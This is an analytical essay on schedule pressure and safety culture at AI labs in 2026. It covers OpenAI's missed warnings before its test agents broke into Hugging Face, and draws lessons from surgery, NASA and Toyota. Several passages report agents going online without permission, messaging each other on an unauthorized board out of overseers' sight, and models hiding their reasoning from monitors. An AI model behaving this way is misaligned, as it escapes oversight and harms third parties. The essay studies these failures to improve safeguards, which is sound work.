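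The Times story also supports another explanation, that OpenAI handled security reports badly whether or not a launch was at stake. Employees said that for months the company had ignored their concerns or acted on them too slowly, including questions about flaws in the software it used for everyday security work. Outsiders had similar experiences. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI at first questioned the firm's methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote dismissively about the effort in a shared chat channel. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, an analyst at the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations. He said the report went nowhere until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

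No launch seems to have depended on either of the outsiders' reports, so a release date can't easily explain the response. A general culture of urgency might, because people who are always busy put off work that isn't for a launch. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of another security company, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure. But a security team might also react this way because it is understaffed or dislikes hearing about its mistakes.

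### Missed signals from May to July

OpenAI published its own investigation on August 26. This table draws on the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and on details of the full technical report given in Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents going online without permission | The work continued |
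| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | The security team opened an incident after agents had caused an outage | The team fixed the faults it knew about, and evaluations resumed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | Nobody had yet connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests |
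| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and made the connection the next day |

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident and were deciding whether to resume the tests did not know about the message board or understand why messages between agents mattered. But on-call responders had traced an alert to the board eight days before the incident, and another team had seen the board in May.

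OpenAI blamed this partly on weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and escalated them. It promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Presumably people had been unsure about these things, which would explain much of the failure even if nobody was in a hurry. But OpenAI had a reason to favor this explanation. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that same week, and a gap in procedure is less embarrassing than a decision to put the schedule first.

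People may also have failed to see how serious the signals were. The on-call staff on June 27 knew what the agents were doing and judged that it could continue. If they had also known about the May sighting, a month without visible harm might have reassured them, much as earlier flights had reassured NASA's managers about foam strikes. A few days after OpenAI disclosed its role, its president, Greg Brockman, said that models had become capable in so many areas that it was sometimes hard to keep track of any one of them (Fortune, 2026). That could explain why OpenAI underestimated its agents in advance, but it is less convincing for the weeks after staff had seen them go online.

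A release deadline is also less likely to have been the direct cause because the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. The executives' reply about shipping on time may have concerned other models, or it may reflect a general habit of rushing tests. The published accounts do not show which.

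More testing time alone would not have helped, because with nobody monitoring them, the agents would have had longer to cause trouble. The two employees had asked for better monitoring, and OpenAI's own findings support them. The company already used software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

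That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the breach and knew by then what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 people looked into an alert and let the evaluation go on. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's rules had before the night of the Challenger teleconference.

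OpenAI did not say why it had left these evaluations unmonitored. It may have been in a hurry or wanted to avoid the cost of the extra computing. Staff may also have thought monitoring unnecessary because they had tested the isolated environment and believed it was secure.

Other labs had similar incidents without any known warning from staff. Meta said that a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and Anthropic blamed the same mistake for three break-ins by its own models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A wrong setting at a contractor is an ordinary security error that people make whether or not they are rushed. But these companies all compete with each other, so their incidents don't show that an unhurried lab would have had them too.

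### After the breach

After July, OpenAI became much more willing to stop work. It paused one kind of training for models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety, and delayed its Astra model. The company said its largest planned training run was still on hold in August and that the work had caused significant costs and delays. In late September, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns.

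OpenAI executives brushed aside a warning in the spring but acted on one in September. Competitive pressure alone can't explain the change, because rivals were still releasing models. Executives may have come to believe the warnings, since agents had by then done roughly what employees feared. Ignoring a warning had also become riskier, with journalists and state officials watching. Either way, how much executives prioritize a launch date seems to depend on how real the danger looks to them.

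When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, he argued that a company that acts only after harm has occurred has a serious problem if the first harm could be very large. He wrote that OpenAI's method of trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as its systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson is a more useful witness than most critics because he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and gave his name. His criticism is not only about speed, since a slow company could also wait for failures before it strengthened its safeguards.

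The cancelled model became news because OpenAI had been about to launch it. Most warnings that people heed are probably much less visible. For example, SecureBio told OpenAI in late October that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra no longer refused certain dangerous biology requests, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version about a week later. Outsiders know about this only because SecureBio published its timeline. When an employee reports a problem and a manager fixes it the same afternoon, neither has any reason to tell the press. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public record what share of warnings OpenAI ignores.

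### The dismissal of three safety employees

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

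According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations, but did not say what they were. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face breach or to the employees' communication with METR.

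In a joint letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking the concerns, reported by The Information in September, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked.

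These accounts conflict on some points, but both could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so without knowing how it treated similar violations by employees who had not raised concerns. OpenAI has not disclosed the details, though it may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding them.

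Neither side said that the three had obstructed a launch. OpenAI had just cancelled a launch and paused some of its training, so it was moving more slowly than usual when it dismissed them. A breakdown of trust or a dispute over confidentiality explains the dismissals at least as well as haste does. Competition could have contributed indirectly, because secrets about unreleased models are worth more when rivals are close, and a company may then punish any loss of them more harshly.

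The dismissals could still affect what happens under the next deadline. The letter described current employees as "afraid to speak" because of how OpenAI had carried out and explained the dismissals. This claim comes from the dismissed employees, who have an obvious interest in the matter. But colleagues could become cautious without proof of retaliation, because they saw three people who had worked on safety leave abruptly and without a full explanation. An employee with doubts about a model might then hesitate to raise them just before a launch. That would be the kind of "climate of silence" that Park studied in software projects.

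### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. He accuses it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from them.

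The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. How much this difference matters depends on how serious the other incidents were and what OpenAI had promised to disclose. It doesn't show that managers ignored staff in those cases, although outsiders have less chance to notice a pattern when a company keeps incidents private.

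Pusateri answered that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other labs have the same problem, the cause is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's managers and could instead be the difficulty of controlling capable agents or the race among the labs. But that would not excuse OpenAI for carrying on after it saw the signs in May.

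The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The May sighting and the June alert are stronger evidence of this than the employees' emails, because they concerned the agents' actual behavior, while the employees warned of weak monitoring in general. Bonta still has to prove his allegations, but he could win without showing that OpenAI was in a hurry, because a company can mislead the public about its safeguards whether they are weak from haste, poor management or lack of skill.

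The lawsuit might still produce better evidence about haste than anything published so far. If it continues, the state could obtain the full email exchange, the test schedules and the on-call staff's messages from June 27, all written before anyone knew the outcome.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, employees of several competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They were particularly worried that AI systems might start designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,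 and Meta* (2026).

More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also lists the chief scientists of Anthropic and Thinking Machines, five of Anthropic's seven cofounders and one of DeepMind's three. Neither account names a company as a signatory. Amodei's signature comes close to an endorsement by Anthropic, but it does not commit the company to any particular action.

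The statement is evidence that people at every level of these labs worry about speed, including some who could change it. Experts told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. If so, a manager who agrees with a worried employee may still keep the launch date, and better internal reporting of concerns would not solve the problem. This explanation is also convenient for executives, because it relieves them of blame for keeping up the pace. OpenAI decided to pause some of its training within weeks of the statement, which suggests that a single company can slow down, at least for a while, when its leaders think the reason is good enough.

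Signing the statement was probably much safer than telling an executive to postpone a launch. The statement made a request to the government, criticized no employer by name and had the support of the most senior people at several employers. Amodei's name was missing at first. Astral Codex Ten guessed that either he had waited to avoid pressuring his employees or the organizers had deliberately left him out until publication. Both guesses assume that a chief executive's signature can influence who else signs. The number of names is therefore a poor guide to how many of these employees would object to a particular release that their managers wanted.

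### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that by November, many employees no longer believed the best unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. People at the labs were debating whether to keep such models for internal use and whether to train new ones. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

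Staff who understood the possible consequences of releasing these models told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is a separate complaint, because an executive who puts profit first may know the danger and accept it. Losing touch with the risks is closer to disbelief than to production pressure, and a later launch date would not help much unless the executive used the time to look at the evidence.

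The sources' main worry is also partly a scientific problem. They described models that hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them, and researchers have no technical way to control the most advanced models. Urgency may leave too little time to solve this problem before the next model comes out, though it did not create it.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are, because anonymous accounts over-represent dissatisfied employees. Suppose that 5% of a lab's employees think a model is too dangerous to release, and that each of them is 20 times as likely to talk to a reporter as a colleague who disagrees. About half of the reporter's sources would then think the model is too dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the true share of worried employees could be much higher. Fear of dismissal could also keep worried employees quiet, which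 would make the fears seem less common than they are. Even if only a small minority is worried, it may be right, especially if it includes the people who tested the model.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. The delay is more informative than the promises because it has already happened, but how much it shows depends on how long it lasted and who asked for it.

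Both companies had so far kept the models in question from the public, so it was not yet known whether executives would act as the employees feared. Employees can express such fears openly when their leaders share them. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei on the same subject. The two OpenAI employees who wrote to their executives earlier in the year were in a harder position because they objected to tests that those executives wanted to finish on time.

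## Measures that protect safety reviews from deadlines

Hospitals have done more than AI labs to test ways of preventing hurried mistakes. In many operating rooms, the team stops at set points to go through a short checklist aloud. One of these points is just before the first cut, when everyone is keen to start.

### Checklists in surgery

Between October 2007 and September 2008, eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. Its designers wanted to improve communication within surgical teams and make care more consistent. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths almost halved, according to *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009).

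Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared over 200,000 operations from before and after the change and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

Organizers in South Carolina invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary twelve-step program for introducing the checklist, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Deaths fell in the 14 hospitals that completed the program and rose slightly in the other 44, Mathias (2017) reported.

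| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in the 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed the program | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| The other 44 South Carolina hospitals | 3.5% | 3.71% |

Ontario's death rate started low because most patients went home the same day, but that does not explain the missing benefit. Among patients who stayed in the hospital, the death rate started at 1.71%, close to the rate in the 2009 study, and fell only to 1.58%. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so there may have been a modest benefit, but not a halving.

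One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals claimed 99% or 100% compliance, but these figures were self-reported. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, thought the list had probably failed because "it was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Researchers who watched British teams found that they completed the pre-surgery checks 55% of the time and the post-surgery checks 9% of the time. Ontario also didn't require formal team training, although most hospitals ran some kind of educational program.

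The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and staff may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. But *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a later randomized trial in two Norwegian hospitals, found that complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% with the checklist, so the effect is probably real. South Carolina's result is weaker evidence, since hospitals that finish a voluntary twelve-step program may be better run to begin with. A checklist seems to help when a team takes it seriously, but a government or manager cannot make that happen just by requiring the checklist.

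Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die, but the researchers suspected that much of this gap came from differences between the patients. Teams have the least time for a checklist when a patient is dying. Similarly, an AI lab should not judge its checklist by comparing launches where teams completed it with launches where they didn't, because teams would be most likely to skip it when they were most rushed.

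At a lab, the equivalent would be a short meeting before each release decision, where each tester says which planned tests have not been run, which results surprised them, and what they would do with another week. To avoid Ontario's problem, someone outside the launch team could compare a random sample of completed checklists with the test logs.

### Pauses and second opinions in diagnosis

Telling people to slow down seems to achieve little. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, found that trainee doctors told to be careful were no more accurate than those told to be quick, although the two groups took part in different years and may have differed in other ways. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites several other studies that found little or no benefit from slowing down, including one that also removed interruptions.

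Giving doctors a method for rethinking a case works slightly better. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled experiments on tools meant to improve doctors' reasoning and found an average gain of 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical doctor with such a tool would outscore about 58% of doctors without one.

Review by a second person may help more. In a randomized trial in six French emergency departments, doctors met three times a day to briefly describe their cases to each other and comment on them. Medical errors affected 6.4% of patients in periods with these meetings and 10.7% in periods without them, according to *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018). The reviewers who identified the errors did not know which periods had the meetings. Most of the reduction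 was in near misses. Serious harm fell by an estimated 29%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase.

This trial is more relevant to a busy lab than the experiments with written cases, because the doctors were treating real patients in a hurried setting. A colleague may notice something that a doctor would not find by pausing to reconsider the same evidence with the same assumptions. An AI lab could have testers from different teams explain their open questions to each other every day or two during a testing window. Each session would take perhaps half an hour, and the sessions could begin well before anyone has to recommend a release. However, an evaluator looking at an unfamiliar kind of model may not be able to tell within minutes what a colleague has missed, as an emergency doctor often can.

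### Independent technical authority at NASA

Pauses don't help if the person who wants to launch can overrule the reviewers' findings. After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers of them, according to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Until then, the shuttle program had been able to waive its own rules. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to Warwick.

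NASA placed the new authority in its chief engineer's office. It also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does its own testing and analysis, so that an objection no longer had to depend on data from the program under review. Roger Boisjoly had no such help at Thiokol, where he spent months asking for tests of cold O-rings.

Early assessments were mixed. According to SpaceRef, a task group that checked NASA's reforms thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, because the authority stood outside the program's budget and schedule pressures. The group was judging the organization's design, before the authority had faced many hard decisions. More critical reviewers, whose observations SpaceRef also published, thought weak leadership had made the shuttle's return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary.

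NASA also reviewed every known violation of the shuttle's requirements and cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. The reduction is one of the few measured results of the reforms. Managers can keep track of 500 exceptions much more easily than 6,000, but the reduction does not show how much safer the shuttle became.

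### Starliner, twenty years later

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, suggests that the reforms did not remove schedule pressure from NASA. Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

Investigators found that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that in the five years before the flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

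While the astronauts waited on the station, technical teams complained that they had too little time to evaluate the data. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. NASA's managers had reversed the burden of proof in the same way the night before the Challenger launch. The program responsible for Starliner initially investigated itself, which NASA's new head, Jared Isaacman, called inconsistent with the agency's safety culture.

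Isaacman took office after the flight, so criticizing these decisions was easier for him than for the people who made them. But he did not shape the investigators' findings, because they had finished their report the month before he arrived, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

NASA eventually made the cautious choice. It brought Starliner back empty, against the wishes of people who wanted to protect the program, and another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one direction of movement. It is hard to know how much the independent engineers influenced that decision, but the case suggests two limits on what such engineers can do. First, NASA had taken a hands-off approach to Boeing's design and lacked the knowledge to judge it properly. Second, the pressure came partly from a goal that senior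 people shared. NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

A comparable authority at an AI lab would control the list of required tests and approve every exception to it. It would need its own testers and computing budget, and access to models from early in training. It would also need to report to the board, because at most labs the chief executive is responsible for both safety and the launch schedule. Even then, its staff would share the company's belief that little time is left, much as NASA's staff shared the agency's wish for a second spacecraft.

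### Testing windows, launch dates and spare staff

Labs can make some decisions better before anyone is in a hurry. For instance, a lab could promise its testers at least three weeks with the final version of any new model. Nobody has tested this by comparing labs that make such a promise with labs that don't. The best evidence is indirect. Patent examiners granted more doubtful patents when they had less time, and drugs approved just before a deadline provide less certain evidence.

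A minimum testing window has to start when the testers have working access to the model. If it starts when the lab sends them a link, they may lose days to setup and usage limits. The window should also restart, at least in part, when the lab changes the model. Otherwise a lab can comply by handing over an early version and replacing it two days before launch.

Testing during training could relieve more of the pressure, because developers would have longer to fix problems before the launch date. Earlier testing would also address harm that a model could do before release. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face breach that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Developers would still need late tests, because later training can add new abilities or undo good behavior.

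A lab could also wait for the results before setting a public launch date. NASA has adopted a version of this rule for Starliner and will not fly another crew until engineers understand and correct the technical causes of the failures. Isaacman also wanted to stop setting target dates that the program could not meet. Repeated delays of a few weeks may be worse than one long delay, because staff never leave the final rush. If a model fails an important test, the lab might do better to withdraw the launch date than to postpone it by a few days.

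None of this works if the reviewers have no spare time. Suppose that models reach a single review team at random moments and that the time each review takes varies widely. If the team is busy for a fraction u of its time, queueing theory gives:

average wait before a review starts = average length of a review × u / (1 − u)

If reviews take five days, a model waits an average of five days for its review to start when the team is busy half the time, 20 days when it is busy 80% of the time, and 95 days when it is busy 95% of the time. Real waits should be shorter because labs plan their launches. A fully occupied team can absorb a surprise only by delaying or shortening some of its work, so a safety team with free afternoons may not be overstaffed, even if it looks that way to a manager. Spare staff would also give a lab time to improve its tests, which a team in a capability trap keeps putting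 off.

### How a lab can waive its own rules

The executives who adopt a minimum review window can usually suspend it, for example by openly granting an exception for an urgent launch. They might also follow the letter of the rule while evading its purpose. A lab could call a new model an update, which the window does not cover, or count 21 days toward the window even if five outside groups had to share one slow connection. It could also reinterpret a result, which is easiest when the threshold depends on judgment, as it did when Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees.

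Each exception can look reasonable. If a rival has just released a similar model, the extra risk from skipping the last four days of testing may be small. But the next team will cite that exception as a precedent, and the rule will then protect only the launches that aren't urgent. NASA accumulated nearly 6,000 waivers on the shuttle without planning to fly it that way.

A lab should still allow exceptions, because it may need to release a security fix quickly, but it should make them harder to grant and easier to see. Someone who is not responsible for the launch could sign each exception, with a written reason and an expiry date, and the system card could list the tests that the lab skipped. The lab could also decide in advance which kinds of emergency qualify. Including competitors' launches would be hard to justify, because they happen almost every week.

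The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that deadlines were useful but recommended that managers evaluate them regularly, so that they would recognize any extra risk they took to meet one. An AI lab could follow this with almost no effort by recording what it gives up whenever it shortens a testing period. However, a hurried manager could easily write that the risk is "acceptable" without assessing it.

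### Pauses, assessors and auditors in 2026

The clearest changes at AI labs in 2026 were delays, such as OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach. Sam Altman said the breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Mills reported that Anthropic also delayed training a recent model and that OpenAI adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

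These delays show that the companies can wait, but not how much risk the waiting removed. OpenAI's pause also came after an incident, and such caution may fade. The Columbia board had no confidence that vigilance after an accident could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. OpenAI's new requirements might last longer than a pause if they bind the people who set the launch dates.

Labs also give outside evaluators internal access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask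 them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors could fix some of the problems outside testers have had. They don't have to wait until two weeks before launch to get a model, and they can see whether a lab has dropped a planned test. But they cannot stop a release, and the lab can presumably end the arrangement. They may also come to share the urgency of the people they work beside. The arrangements are only weeks old, so nobody has measured whether they change any decisions. A useful first measure would be how often a lab delays or changes something because an assessor objected.

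Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, six companies agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. A company that hires an auditor to meet a deadline might choose one who is quick and undemanding, which would repeat Ontario's problem at greater expense.

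A draft bill that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published in June would require frontier labs to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a lab's precautions were adequate as well as whether it followed its own policy. The draft did not require companies to act on the findings, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In a policy proposal that month, OpenAI supported compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models but opposed letting the evaluators block a release.

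President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. In practice, this could work as a minimum window, although one commentator pointed out that the review may come too late. Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

No one has yet measured how these steps affect the quality of safety decisions, whereas researchers tested the surgical checklist and the French doctors' meetings by counting harm to patients. Labs could run similar tests on a small scale, for example by randomly choosing some evaluations for a second team to cross-check and counting the additional faults it finds.

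### The objection that delay only helps rivals

A lab that waits for its reviewers may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. If careful labs fall behind, the least careful ones will have the most influence over how AI develops. The employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" accepts part of this objection, saying that no lab could slow down alone under such intense competition.

Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two labs each decide whether to wait for their testers or to rush, and that these numbers show how well each outcome suits them:

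| | Lab B waits | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets one point more by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3.

The objection is much weaker against a few weeks of testing than against a long pause. A lab might release a model every six weeks and add two weeks of testing to each one. If it keeps developing the next model during testing, every launch moves back by two weeks but the launches stay six weeks apart, so after a year the lab is still only two weeks behind. The delay would grow only if testing took people or computers away from development, or if each model had to wait for the last one's results. The lab could still lose some customers because of a two-week delay, but the delay is unlikely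 to decide who leads the field.

The table may also overstate the payoff for a lab that rushes. OpenAI's poorly monitored tests led to a breach, a lawsuit and a costly pause in training. If being the only lab to rush were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each lab would do best to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. Each would then mainly need reassurance that the other will wait, which is easier to provide than a penalty large enough to outweigh a real advantage.

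Labs also face this choice repeatedly. With the original numbers, suppose each lab waits until the other rushes, and then always rushes. A lab that rushes first gains one point now and loses two in every later round. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the lab cares at least a third as much about each release as about the one before it. This reasoning fails if executives believe the next model will decide the race, so a culture of urgency can make cooperation harder even when cooperating would benefit everyone.

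It also fails if the labs can't tell whether their rivals are skimping on safety testing. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it could in principle report on testing times at both. Publishing how long testers had with each model and how many planned tests the lab dropped would reveal few technical secrets.

Binding rules would be more reliable, because a lab could slow down knowing that its rivals had to do the same. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' statement and had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. But American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and Axios reported that labs and policymakers feared giving up the lead to China. That fear is a serious argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but not against a few more days of testing.

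## Measures that help staff raise concerns and get them acted on

A longer testing window does little good if testers keep quiet about the problems they find, or if managers hear about them and launch anyway. People at Versity.com hid their doubts from each other, so the company needed ways to get them to speak up. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 had already written to their executives, so training them to be more assertive would not have helped.

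Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers raise 60% of their serious concerns and managers properly investigate half of those, or 30% of all serious concerns. If testers raised 90%, the share properly investigated would rise to 45%, but encouraging testers alone could never lift it above 50%. If managers also properly investigated 90% of the concerns they heard, it would reach 81%. In practice, ignoring concerns would also discourage people from raising them.

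### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have tried to teach staff to challenge colleagues. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with 71 practicing anesthesiologists. About half, chosen at random, attended it before a simulated operation, and the rest attended afterwards. During the operation, each participant had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist at different points. Videos showed no significant difference in speaking up between the groups at any of these points.

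An experiment with about 35 people in each group would usually detect a rise from 50% to 80% in the share who speak up, but it would often miss a smaller one, so the workshop may have helped a little. Pian-Smith and colleagues found an improvement after a similar workshop, according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*. However, participants still spoke up less than the researchers had hoped, even though the researchers had told them to expect chances to practice it.

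Other studies are more encouraging, but many relied on self-reports. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, describes two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training and three in which more participants felt able to speak up. Walther (2022) reported better attitudes to safety and more self-reported speaking up after a program that combined online lessons with simulations. Feeling able to object is easier than actually objecting, as Park's role-play about the boss who disliked bad news also suggests.

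Raemer and colleagues asked the anesthesiologists what had held them back from speaking up. They most often mentioned uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for that person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. A short workshop can't do much about most of these. Participants also said that a second opinion or other help made it easier to speak up. A lab could easily provide this by naming a colleague whom a tester can ask, before anyone has to make a formal complaint, whether a strange result looks serious.

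Regular pauses to talk may help too. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, surgical teams added short briefings during operations. Scrub technicians, circulating nurses and anesthesia staff then found it easier to speak up, although their ratings were already high. Anesthesia staff and circulating nurses found speaking up harder during difficult operations, when an objection is likely to matter most. The study compared periods before and after the change without a control group, so something else could have caused the improvement.

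### Psychological safety

Many of these programs aim to increase psychological safety. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, defined the term in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. A team can have a good safety climate, meaning that it places a high value on safety, and still make a junior member afraid of looking foolish.

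Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. This was a correlation, and discussing errors may also make teams feel safer. Psychological safety also mainly helps people raise concerns. A tester may feel comfortable telling a manager about every problem, but the manager may still refuse to delay a launch.

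### The authority to stop work

Some employers let the worker who notices a problem stop the job. At Toyota's factories, an assembly worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station. Oil companies have a similar policy called stop-work authority, and US rules have required offshore operators to adopt it since 2013.

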